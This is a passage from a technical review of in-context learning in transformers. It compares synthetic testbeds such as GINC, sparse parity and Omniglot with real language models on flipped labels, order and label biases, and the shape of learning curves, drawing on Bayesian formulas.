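The second setting is a classification task called sparse parity. Each input has hidden features with values +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, which vary by task. Most training tasks use pairs from a small set of important features. Network size here means the number of attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel within a layer. The best small network handles only the important features, and the best large one contains the small one plus heads for the other features. With eight features, two of them important, the small network has four heads and the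 large one has eight. The small network then picks up half as much irrelevant variation as the large one, measured as a squared magnitude.

That variation comes from the inputs, not from wrong labels. The result also requires tasks with unimportant features to be rare in training. In the eight-feature example, with a moderate correlation between features and labels (0.1 on a scale that runs up to 0.25), such tasks must make up less than about 1.5% of training tasks.

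Neither setting explains why a model's size affects its response to flipped labels. In the regression network, the labels enter as a sum, so flipping all of them reverses the sign of the prediction. Networks of every rank therefore follow the flip completely, from the first demonstration. In the parity network, the optimal heads come in pairs with opposite weights, and their outputs are added. The sum depends only on the absolute value of the evidence, so flipping every label leaves the answer unchanged at both sizes. $R_k$, the share of answers that a flip reverses, is thus always one in the regression network and always zero in the parity network, whereas in real models it lies in between and depends on size.

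The paper connects its theory to flipped labels by treating a larger flipped share as more label noise. This is reasonable up to a share of one half, since each flipped label weakens the evidence for the usual mapping. Beyond one half, the flipped labels form a consistent rule of their own. The regression setting cannot reproduce a model following that rule over a stored one, because it has no stored rule.

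Another experiment supports the more limited claim that larger models take in more of the prompt. Each film review in the prompts had an irrelevant sentence next to it. The final layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model attended mainly to the review, while the final layer of the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both sentences. This agrees with the theory's account of distraction, but the result covers only one layer in each of two models and 100 prompts, and attention to a sentence does not show that the sentence changed the answer.

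### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, built a testbed in which the prompt can contradict labels stored in the weights. (Their lead author is not the Chan of the 2022 study of handwritten characters.) The inputs are noisy vectors from ten classes, five common and five rare, and 90% of the queries come from the common classes. Each prompt has one demonstration, which belongs to the query's class in 90% of training prompts. A two-layer transformer can therefore either copy the label from the prompt or learn which label goes with each class.

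At test time, the experimenters shifted the labels by one place within each group of classes, so every class got another class's label. Under the new labels, a model would be right if it copied the label from a relevant prompt and wrong if it answered from its weights.

With little training data, the transformer learned to copy. As the number of training examples grew, it returned to the stored labels, sooner for common classes than for rare ones. For a while it could use both methods. When the inputs were noisier, which makes classes harder to memorize, it kept copying throughout. With 95 rare classes instead of five, copying lasted longer but eventually disappeared.

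Chan and colleagues explain this as a choice, made separately for each kind of input, between a predictor based on weights and one based on the prompt. With $C$ classes and $N_x$ training examples of a given input, the first predictor's excess loss is approximately

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

For ten classes, that is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The second predictor's loss cannot fall below a limit that depends on how many irrelevant labels the prompt contains. Once stored knowledge is accurate enough, using it works better than copying from prompts that are sometimes irrelevant.

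The experiment reproduces one part of the flipped-label effect, a stored association that gets stronger with training and overrides the prompt. It also suggests a prediction to test in real models, that they should resist contradiction more on frequent facts than on rare ones. But it varied the amount of data, not the size of the model, so it does not address the PaLM result. Each prompt also had only one demonstration, so the experiment cannot show whether more contradictory labels would eventually override the stored association.

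The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, for example that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then placed a contradictory statement before the question, saying that Kaitlyn lives in the imaginary city of Kjheergg. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized city instead, and even when it did not, it gave that city a higher probability than the original model had. This shift toward the memorized answer matches the testbed, although eight questions are very few and a plain statement differs from a set of labeled examples.

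### How reliable the prompts were in training

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) varied the reliability of both the labels in the prompt and the labels learned during training. The experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and gave each of its 1,623 characters a label of 0 or 1. Every prompt had two demonstrations, one of which showed the same character as the query. That demonstration's label was correct with probability $\rho$ and flipped otherwise. The true labels could also change from one training step to the next, making previously learned labels out of date.

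This design controls both quantities in the two-task formula. The error rate $e$ is $1-\rho$, and the prior depends on how likely a stored label is to be still correct. If that probability is $s$ and the prompt disagrees with the stored label, the odds that the prompt is right are

$$\frac{\rho(1-s)}{(1-\rho)s}$$

An ideal predictor follows the more reliable source. With $\rho=0.95$ and $s=0.90$, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favor of the prompt, but raising $s$ to 0.99 makes them about 5 to 1 against it.

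To see which source a trained model used, Ku and colleagues labeled the demonstrations with a new, independent assignment. They measured the model's error against the label implied by the prompt and against the stored one, then computed

$$S_{\text{ICL}}=\frac{E_{\text{stored}}}{E_{\text{prompt}}+E_{\text{stored}}}$$

A score near one means the model follows the prompt, and a score near zero means it follows its weights. The four-layer transformers behaved largely as the odds suggest, relying on their weights when labels were stable and on the prompt when labels changed often and prompts were reliable.

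The exception was transformers trained only on prompts with correct labels, which kept following the prompt even if the true labels never changed. Copying labels from the prompt and memorizing all 1,623 labels both work perfectly in that case, but copying is easier to learn. Because this training never penalizes copying, it doesn't teach the model to resist flipped labels. A testbed meant to reproduce resistance to wrong labels should therefore include some wrong labels in its training prompts, or at least some prompts where the labels do not help.

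Ease of learning also affected which strategy appeared first. With stable labels, the transformers relied first on the prompt and later on their weights. When Ku and colleagues cut the number of characters to 100 and kept prompts 95% reliable, memorizing became easier, and the model relied first on its weights and later on the prompt. It also started with its weights in a second task, predicting points on a sine wave. Whether a model in a testbed resists false labels can therefore depend on when training stops.

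The conflicts in these two testbeds differ from flipped labels because the prompt can include another example of the query's own class, so the model only has to copy that example's label. In a sentiment prompt with flipped labels, the demonstrations are other reviews, so the model has to infer that "Positive" and "Negative" are swapped and apply the swap to a review it has not seen. A closer test would train on classes that share a general rule, reverse that rule in the demonstrations, and use a query from a class that the prompt does not show.

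### Tolerating noise is a different ability

A model can predict correctly despite some wrong labels even if it attaches no prior meaning to the labels. In the two-task formula with $p=0.5$, neither mapping is preferred at the start. If four of 16 labels are flipped, the log odds still favor the majority's mapping by 17.6, which makes it practically certain. A predictor with a strong preference for the usual mapping ($p=0.001$) gives the same answer. The two predictors give different answers only when between 50% and 60% of the 16 labels are flipped. At one half, the first favors neither mapping, while the second still gives its usual answer.

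Experiments with a small share of wrong labels therefore cannot show that a testbed has a semantic prior. This limits what we can conclude from the noise tests in Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, one of which used GINC. A task vector is a pattern of internal activity that encodes the task in a prompt. Copying this pattern into the model as it processes a query without demonstrations lets the model perform the task.

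Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on a version of GINC. Some models learned only to predict the next token. For the others, the training objective also rewarded task vectors that worked when copied into a new document. When each token in the demonstrations had a 0.1 probability of being replaced with a random one, the models trained with the task-vector objective did better.

The models trained to form task vectors also did better on RegBench, a testbed whose sequences come from random finite automata, when 4 of the 32 labels in a prompt (12.5%) were replaced. But these models had an advantage without noise in both testbeds, so their higher accuracy on noisy prompts does not by itself show that they tolerate noise better. Showing that would require comparing how much accuracy each model loses when noise is added.

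A second pair of tests comes closer to a real conflict. In GINC, Yang and colleagues changed the underlying hidden Markov model at the second demonstration. In RegBench, they took 4 of the 32 demonstrations from a different automaton. Unlike random tokens, these demonstrations contain consistent evidence for another task. But that task comes from the same family and has no special status in the training data, so the tests still do not set the prompt against an answer favored by training.

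GINC could support such a test with two changes. Experimenters would make one concept much more common than the others in training, so that the model favors it. They would then generate each demonstration's input from that concept and its label from a rare one. Labels from the common concept would serve as a baseline, and random tokens as a control. The number of demonstrations at which the model switched to the rare concept's labels would correspond to the number at which a real model switches to flipped labels. Varying how common the favored concept is would show whether a stronger prior delays the switch, as the two-task formula predicts.

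## Do models trained on synthetic sequences show order, frequency and format biases?

Some of the biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 would be correct behavior for a model trained on certain kinds of data, so a testbed's scores should be compared with those of the ideal predictor for its data.

### When order should not matter

Order made no difference in the two-task example because the evidence was a product. The same holds whenever the demonstrations are independent of each other once the task $\theta$ is fixed:

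$$p(D_k\mid\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(x_i,y_i\mid\theta)$$

The posterior over tasks depends on the demonstrations only through this product, so reordering them does not change it. If the query's label depends only on the query and the task, the prediction also stays the same. An ideal Bayesian predictor for such data, which statisticians call exchangeable, therefore has an order sensitivity of zero.

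A model trained on synthetic sequences can show an order effect because order carries information in its training data, because its architecture treats positions differently, or because training has not brought it to the ideal predictor.

Regression testbeds rule out the first explanation. The slope estimates in the previous section depend on the demonstrations only through the sums $\sum_i x_iy_i$ and $\sum_i x_i^2$, which are the same in any order. Any order sensitivity in a transformer trained on such data must come from the network or its training.

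In hidden Markov data, order can carry information because each state depends on the one before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each label in a corpus repeats the previous label with probability 0.8. After three positive labels and then a negative one, the ideal predictor gives Negative a probability of 0.8. If the negative label comes first and the three positive ones follow, it gives Positive a probability of 0.8. A recency bias is therefore rational for this corpus.

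Something similar may happen in GINC, whose documents usually keep the same entity from one token to the next. This gives a model trained on them some basis for predicting that the query continues from the last demonstration. Experimenters know all the probabilities in the generator, so they could compute the ideal prediction for every order of a prompt and make the comparison missing from the original study.

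A model can be sensitive to order without having a recency bias. In the Markov-chain testbed of Edelman and colleagues, the best predictor gives B the highest probability after the sequence A B A B A, even though A is the most recent symbol, because B followed every earlier A.

### Counting labels

A simple count shows how large a rational majority-label bias can be. Imagine a predictor that learns nothing from the query and was trained on documents in which every share of positive labels, from none to all, was equally common. After $k$ labels, of which $k_+$ are positive, its best estimate is

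$$p(\text{positive})=\frac{k_++1}{k+2}$$

Three positive labels and one negative, in any order, give Positive a probability of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67. One positive and three negative give it 0.33. The majority-label measure $B_{\text{maj}}$ is the difference, 0.33. If a testbed instead draws every label by a fair coin flip, the ideal value of $B_{\text{maj}}$ is zero.

This predictor cannot explain the effect of order on GPT-3, which mostly answered Negative after three positive reviews and a negative one. That requires later labels to count for more. If each step back from the query multiplies a label's weight by $\delta$, the estimate becomes

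$$p(\text{positive})=\frac{1+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+}\delta^{\,k-i}}{2+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta^{\,k-i}}$$

With $\delta=0.5$, four labels have weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, from first to last. Three positives followed by a negative give 1.875 / 3.875 = 0.48, while a negative followed by three positives gives 2.75 / 3.875 = 0.71. In balanced four-shot prompts, the recency measure $B_j$ is 0.18 for the last position and −0.12 for the first. Discounting makes sense if label frequencies drift within a document, because older labels are then weaker evidence of the current frequencies.

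In the counting formula, common-token bias corresponds to unequal starting counts, such as 3 for a label word that was common in training and 1 for a rare one. The common word then gets a share of 0.75 without demonstrations, 0.63 after two demonstrations of each label and 0.52 after 20 of each. If real models work this way, the bias should fade as more balanced demonstrations are added, which researchers could test.

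### Transformers trained where order means nothing

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, studied how the order of demonstrations affects in-context learning of linear regression. They compared a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with DeepSet, a simpler network that averages its internal representations of the demonstrations, so their order cannot affect its predictions. They also tested a transformer that used the same positional encoding, the signal that normally marks each token's position, for every position.

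On data like that used in training, DeepSet and the ordinary transformer both came close to the standard statistical solutions. The experimenters then shifted the inputs, added noise to the labels, or raised the number of demonstrations from the training maximum of 50 to as many as 100. The ordinary transformer got slightly worse beyond 50 demonstrations, and it did worse than DeepSet with the largest input shift. The transformer with identical positional encodings did best overall.

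Chen and colleagues conclude that order invariance is crucial under such shifts, but they report prediction errors and did not test whether reordering prompts changed the answers. DeepSet and the modified transformer also differed in accuracy although both were meant to be invariant, so invariance can't be the whole explanation. Identical encodings may not make a transformer fully invariant, because with causal attention later tokens attend to more of the prompt than earlier ones.

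Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) tested for order effects more directly in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences of independent zeros and ones, using four kinds of positional encoding or none, and then reordered the sequences 500 times. The variance of the predictions across orders was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ with positional encoding, and zero to within numerical precision without it.

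These effects are real but tiny in the small transformers. For the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, on a similar task with 16 demonstrations, the variance was $5.1\times10^{-3}$. If this figure and the one for the small transformers are both variances of a predicted probability, the typical change is about 7 percentage points in Qwen and at most 0.1 percentage points in the small transformers. By this measure, the testbed does not reproduce the order sensitivity of real models.

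Chlon and colleagues show that positional encoding is enough to create order effects, but they did not test the effect of a causal mask. Their networks had no mask, and could not have been exactly invariant to order with one. Their conclusion that order effects come from the positional encoding and not from the architecture therefore goes too far.

Their theory also helps explain why training may leave some order sensitivity behind. They prove that a model's average loss over different orders equals the loss of its averaged prediction plus a penalty for varying with order. This penalty can be very small. Suppose the right probability is 0.67 and a model gives 0.60 in one order and 0.74 in another. Its average is exactly right, and the 14-point swing adds only about 0.01 natural log units to the loss per prediction, less than 2% of the unavoidable loss of 0.63. Removing the swing would therefore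 barely reduce the training loss.

### Causal and prefix attention

Prefix attention lifts the causal restriction within the prompt, so that all the demonstrations can draw on each other. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analyzed both for linear regression, using simplified linear attention with weights chosen by hand. As the number of layers grows, prefix attention reaches the least-squares solution, which does not depend on order. Causal attention instead ends up with weights that follow this rule:

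$$w_{j+1}=w_j+\frac{(y_{j+1}-w_jx_{j+1})\,x_{j+1}^{\top}}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}$$

Here $w_j$ is the estimate after $j$ demonstrations. Each step changes the estimate just enough to fit the newest demonstration exactly, even if that worsens the fit to older ones. If the inputs are one-dimensional and all equal 1, with labels 1, 1, 1 and −1 in that order, the causal rule ends at −1, while least squares gives the average label, 0.5. If the −1 comes first, the causal rule ends at 1 and least squares still gives 0.5. So a causal mask can, in principle, produce an extreme recency bias on data where order carries no information.

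Trained transformers may learn to correct for this. Ding and colleagues trained 24-layer transformers with standard attention on three artificial tasks, each with 40 demonstrations. The table shows test errors for the models with separate weights in each layer.

| Task | Prefix attention | Causal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (squared error) | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Non-linear regression (squared error) | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
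| Three-class classification (% wrong) | 27.6 | 32.1 |

Shuffling the demonstrations during training helped the causal models, but models with prefix attention generally still did better. These results fit the theory, although higher error alone does not show that a model is sensitive to order.

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, measured order sensitivity, but in pretrained models. They placed ten demonstrations in 20 random orders and took a majority vote over the answers. They then calculated the share of correctly voted test cases in which at least one order gave a wrong answer. On film reviews with five sentiment levels, this share was 7% to 19% for three models with prefix-style attention and 45% to 58% for four causal models. On MMLU exam questions, it was 10% to 11% for the prefix-style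 models and 18% to 25% for the causal models.

The two groups also differ in training data and tuning, so the mask may not cause the whole gap. Flan-T5-XXL, the least order-sensitive model on the film reviews, also had the lowest majority-vote accuracy there, at 36%. A model that gave every review the same label would have an order sensitivity of zero.

Ding and colleagues had a better-matched set of models. They pretrained versions of T5, a Google language model, on the same corpus with either a prefix or a causal mask, then tuned them identically. The largest prefix version scored 39.5% on five-shot MMLU, and the causal version scored 30.5%. Applying Xiang and colleagues' measure to these pairs would isolate the effect of the mask.

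Researchers have also used order sensitivity as evidence about the learning rule. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared few-shot prompting of LLaMA-7B with training the model on the same eight news texts by three gradient methods. Order affected the prompted model's predictions much more than the trained model's. This counts against the idea that prompting imitates repeated gradient training on the demonstrations. Because the training ran for up to 200 passes, the result is weaker evidence against the rule Ding and colleagues derived, which passes over the demonstrations only once.

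### How attention could weight labels

The discounted count has a plausible counterpart inside real models. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) began with a case study of GPT-2 Large, then studied Llama-7B and GPT-J on classification with the labels "foo" and "bar". They found 12 attention heads in each model, about 1% of the total in Llama, that strongly affected its answers. Disabling the relevant heads lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

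In their account, these heads compare the query with each demonstration and copy label information in proportion to the similarity. A head's attention weights add up to one, so if three demonstrations are labeled "foo", one is labeled "bar", and all four are equally similar to the query, "foo" gets 0.75 of the attention and "bar" gets 0.25. This would produce majority-label bias. Positional encoding adds weight to later positions, so it acts like the discount $\delta$.

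Two interventions support this account. Removing one "foo" demonstration shifted attention toward the "bar" labels. Removing the positional part of the attention calculation in the 12 heads reduced how much accuracy varied between demonstration orders, by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining variation partly to earlier layers. They did not train a testbed, so it is unknown whether small models develop the same heads.

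The effect of position may be modest in some models. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) estimated how much each demonstration affected the performance of OPT-6.7B, testing all 24 orders of four-shot prompts on an inference task. Influence rose steadily toward the end of the prompt, but the first and last positions differed by only about 2%.

Order can also have large effects on individual prompts even when the average bias is small. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), some attention heads favor late demonstrations, while other components, which the paper calls brakes, cancel this preference. With 12 demonstrations, reordering left the average result unchanged but shifted the result by more than one natural log unit on about half of the prompts. With 24 brakes disabled, the model preferred whichever label came last. A testbed therefore needs to measure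 both $B_j$ and the share of answers that change with order.

### Do language models meet the Bayesian order condition?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a condition that every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data must satisfy, known as the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

Here $Z_{1:n}$ are the observations so far, and $k$ is any positive whole number. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next one. If it generates the next ten flips itself, many times over, its average prediction for the flip after those ten should still be 0.6. Otherwise the model changes its average estimate without any new information.

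With 50 observed coin flips, GPT-3, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 mostly met the condition when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from the condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both clearly deviated on a task about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips.

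Satisfying the martingale property would not prove that order is irrelevant. For example, a predictor could start at 0.5 and move a fifth of the way toward each new label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Three positives followed by a negative take it to 0.60, while a negative followed by three positives takes it to 0.69, so it has a recency bias. It still satisfies the martingale property exactly, because if its current estimate is $q$ and the next label is positive with probability $q$, its expected new estimate is $0.8q+0.2q=q$. Testbeds therefore also need to test the effect of reordering directly.

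Chlon and colleagues accept that real models violate exact order invariance but argue that the violations can add little to prediction loss. After 256 binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was only 0.020 bits per symbol higher than that of the Bayesian reference, with 1% uniform guessing mixed into the model's predictions. This weakens the case for calling the model non-Bayesian in a practical sense. Order effects remain just as useful as a criterion for testbeds, because reordering can still change a nearly optimal model's answers on close cases.

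They also restarted Qwen2.5-7B's position numbers at each demonstration, which reduced the variance across orders by a factor of about 21 and raised the loss by only 0.02. In a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss by 0.54. Real models evidently use positions when order matters. Training a testbed on a corpus in which order never matters does not reward this use of positions.

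### What formatting means in a testbed

The Bayesian baseline extends to formatting. If a prompt has format $f$, the odds between two tasks change by the factor

$$\frac{p(f\mid\theta_1)}{p(f\mid\theta_2)}$$

If each format is equally common in every task, this factor is one and an ideal predictor ignores the format. But if a vertical bar separates examples in 20% of one task's documents and 2% of another's, seeing the bar multiplies the odds of the first task over the second by ten, slightly more than one flipped demonstration did in the two-task example. Web text probably contains many such associations, so some format sensitivity in language models may be rational.

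The obvious counterparts of formatting in an artificial corpus are the delimiter, the length of the examples and the position of the label. The corpora described earlier cover these unevenly:

- **Delimiter:** GINC has only one, so it has no equivalent formats to compare. Many regression testbeds have no delimiter at all.
- **Length:** Longer examples in GINC also carry more evidence about the task. The varying amounts of filler that Vasudeva and colleagues used in fine-tuning are closer to a pure change of format.
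- **Label position:** This is fixed in GINC. Hahn and Goyal moved only the intermediate result, which changes what the model can use when it answers.

A proper test would include several interchangeable delimiters in training, choose them independently of the task, and switch them at test time. The ideal predictor would then have a format sensitivity of zero, so any spread in accuracy would come from the network or its training. In a second corpus, the experimenter could tie delimiters to tasks and check whether the spread grows closer to that of real models.

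### Scoring all three label biases together

None of the testbed results described here includes scores for majority-label, recency and common-token bias together, and it is unclear whether such scores exist elsewhere. This is also true of testbeds with bursty or Zipf-distributed classes, though their data should favor some of these biases. In the bursty sequences of the handwritten-character study by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, a label that recurs in the prompt is more likely to be right than one that appears once. In Zipf-distributed data, labels tied to common classes are also common. These properties of the data don't establish whether the trained models have biases of the expected size.

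One experiment could measure all three. Researchers would generate two corpora with the same tasks and the same uneven frequencies of label words. In the exchangeable corpus, each document would have a single sampled label balance throughout. In the drifting corpus, the balance would change gradually within a document. On each corpus, they would train one transformer with causal attention and one with prefix attention, both with positional encoding, and save checkpoints during training.

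They would then compute $B_{\text{maj}}$, $B_j$ and $\lambda$ for each model and for the ideal predictor of its corpus, using identical prompts. Subtracting the ideal predictor's score from the model's would leave the part of each bias that the data do not justify. A likely cause is incomplete training if that part shrinks from one checkpoint to the next, or the causal mask if it persists only under causal attention. They would take the same measurements on base language models to get target values for the synthetic models, using unrelated labels to limit the influence of word meaning.

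The most informative comparison is between the two causal models. If the model trained on exchangeable data has as much recency bias as the one trained on drifting data, recency bias is a poor criterion for judging an artificial corpus, because the architecture would produce it with either corpus. If only the model trained on drifting data has a bias as strong as that of real models, the match would be evidence that the drifting corpus shares a relevant property with text.

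## Can the effect of adding demonstrations serve as a quantitative test?

Rising accuracy alone is a weak test, but an in-context learning curve also shows how many demonstrations a model needs before it improves, how fast it improves and where it levels off. If real models have a characteristic curve, a testbed should reproduce those numbers too.

### Curves that rise and level off

GPT-3's input could hold at most about 100 demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues could see only the start of the curve. Even that part was not always smooth, since performance on LAMBADA dropped early on.

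Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured accuracy with many more demonstrations. They tested versions of Llama-2-7B with context windows of 4,000, 32,000 or 80,000 tokens, along with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on five classification datasets. They drew demonstrations at random and allowed only valid labels as answers. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama by 37 points on average. On nearly every dataset, accuracy kept rising or leveled off without a significant decline.

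They define the saturation point as the smallest tested number of demonstrations at which a model reaches 95% of its own maximum accuracy. The table shows this point for each of three models.

| Dataset | Classes | Llama-2, 32,000 tokens | Llama-2, 80,000 tokens | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| TREC-fine (detailed question types) | 50 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
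| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Banking-77 (bank customers' queries) | 77 | 500 | 750 | 500 |
| Clinic-150 (requests in several domains) | 151 | 750 | 1,000 | 750 |

Datasets with more classes generally saturate later. To test whether the number of classes causes this, Bertsch and colleagues removed a random half of the labels from each dataset. For the 80,000-token Llama, Clinic-150 then saturated after 23% of the available input instead of 50%. But TREC-fine saturated slightly later than before, so the number of classes is only part of the explanation.

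The method of choosing demonstrations also changes the curve. On Banking-77, picking examples that resembled the query, rather than random ones, raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by 4.9 points with 1,500. A curve for similar examples therefore starts higher and is flatter than a curve for random ones.

### Curves that peak early

Some recent studies found that accuracy fell when prompts contained too many demonstrations. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, call this over-prompting. They asked seven instruction-tuned models to sort software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program should do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed or security. Prompts had up to 160 demonstrations. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with about 5 to 20 demonstrations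 and gradually got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start.

Tang and colleagues produced these curves using examples selected for their similarity to the query. Each additional example was therefore less relevant than the ones already chosen, which could explain part of the decline. Repeating the test with the same numbers of randomly chosen examples would separate the effect of prompt length from that of relevance.

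In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) tested language models on arithmetic in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. They report that accuracy leveled off at around 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50. The evidence for the decline is weak, because they describe their experiments as using 0 to 50 examples and say their graph only partly shows the pattern.

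Their results at 10 examples are better documented. Random examples raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 63.5% to 90.5% on the simplest expressions but left it at about 14% on expressions with three levels of brackets. The prompt stated the unusual rule, so the model presumably failed on the harder expressions because it could not carry out the calculation, a problem that more evidence about which task to perform doesn't fix.

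In natural language inference, the best number of examples varied with the model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on three datasets with up to 15 examples. Gemma-2-9B did best with 10 or 15 examples on every dataset, while Llama-3.1-8B did best with one on all three. In many cases, scores barely changed with the number of examples, so which number scored best may mean little.

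On MNLI, one of the datasets, Phi-4-mini's curve was far from flat. With up to five examples, the model's predictions collapsed, and with one example it gave nearly every query the same label. With 15 examples, it was about as accurate as Gemma-2-9B. Testing only up to five examples would have suggested that demonstrations harm this model.

Real models therefore do not share a single curve. These studies used instruction-tuned models and prompts that described the task, which makes demonstrations partly redundant. Bertsch and colleagues mostly tested models on tasks with many unfamiliar classes, where demonstrations supply more new information. A testbed should be compared with a reference curve from the same kind of task it models.

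### Four formulas for the curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four formulas. They took the first two below from earlier work by Anil and colleagues. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations and $\ell(n)$ the loss, meaning the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. Three of the formulas describe how the loss falls:

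- **Power law:** $\ell(n)=Cn^{-\alpha}+E$
- **Bounded power law:** $\ell(n)=C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}+E$
- **Logistic:** $\ell(n)=\dfrac{C}{1+(n/n_c)^{\alpha}}+E$

$E$ is the loss that remains after very many demonstrations, $C$ sets the size of the improvement, and $\alpha$ sets its speed. The power law has no finite value at $n=0$, so it cannot describe a prompt without demonstrations. The other two start at $C+E$ and begin to fall substantially as $n$ approaches $n_c$.

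These formulas describe the curve without explaining it. The fourth follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a model knows $M$ tasks, that task $m$ has prior probability $\rho_m$, and that it gives the right answer to each demonstration probability $P_m$. The derivation treats all demonstrations as equally informative, so after $n$ of them the probability of the whole prompt under task $m$ is $P_m^n$. Bayes' rule gives the task's posterior:

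$$p(m\mid n)=\frac{\rho_mP_m^{\,n}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_jP_j^{\,n}}$$

Multiplying each posterior by $P_m$ and adding the results gives the probability of the next right answer. Arora and colleagues then replace $n$ with $Kn$ in the exponents, because a demonstration can provide more or less evidence than one step of the formula assumes:

$$p(n)=\frac{\sum_m\rho_mP_m^{\,Kn+1}}{\sum_m\rho_mP_m^{\,Kn}}$$

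The formula has three kinds of parameters:

- **Task priors**, $\rho_m$: how probable the model considers each task before any demonstration.
- **Per-example probabilities**, $P_m$: how well each task predicts the right answers.
- **Learning efficiency**, $K$: how much evidence the model takes from each demonstration.

In an example with invented numbers, the right task has a prior of 0.1, the wrong task has a prior of 0.9, and $K$ is 1. The right task gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, and the wrong task gives it 0.3. Without demonstrations, the probability of a correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Each demonstration triples the odds of the right task.

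| Demonstrations | Odds of the right task | Its posterior | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The curve approaches 0.90, the right task's per-example probability. If $K$ were 0.5, the model would need twice as many demonstrations to reach each value.

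With two tasks, the law is an S-shaped curve between a floor $P_-$ and a ceiling $P_+$:

$$p(n)=P_-+\frac{P_+-P_-}{1+e^{-(b+\gamma n)}},\qquad b=\ln\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-},\qquad \gamma=K\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}$$

Bigelow and colleagues used a closely related formula for the switch between two interpretations of a prompt. They replaced $\gamma n$ with $\gamma n^{1-\alpha}$ because earlier studies had found that log probabilities follow a power law in the length of the prompt, which would not happen if each demonstration added the same amount of evidence. The Bayesian law is the special case $\alpha = 0$.

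The Bayesian law can never produce a rise in loss, no matter how many tasks it includes, because every demonstration shifts weight toward the tasks that best predict the right answers. The other three formulas cannot produce one either when $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive. So none of the four fits over-prompting, Phi-4-mini's early collapse, or the drops that Xie and colleagues saw in a version of GINC. The early ascent in Lin and Lee's regression testbed requires a richer model, in which the inputs can point to the wrong task.

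### How well the formulas fit GINC

GINC is useful for testing the Bayesian law because the experimenter knows the true priors. Arora and colleagues generated a corpus from five equally common hidden Markov models, with a vocabulary of 50, and trained seven transformers with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. They trained every model with about the same computation because they had found that small models were undertrained when all sizes got the same number of training steps. The 4-layer model's validation loss was then almost equal to the 12-layer model's (1.333 and 1.330). The much larger gap that Xie and colleagues reported may therefore have come mostly from training the small model too little.

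The 1- and 2-layer models showed no in-context learning, so Arora and colleagues excluded them from the averages. For the others, they recorded the probability of the right final token in demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. They measured fit by the normalized root mean squared error:

$$\text{NRMSE}=\frac{1}{\bar y}\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}$$

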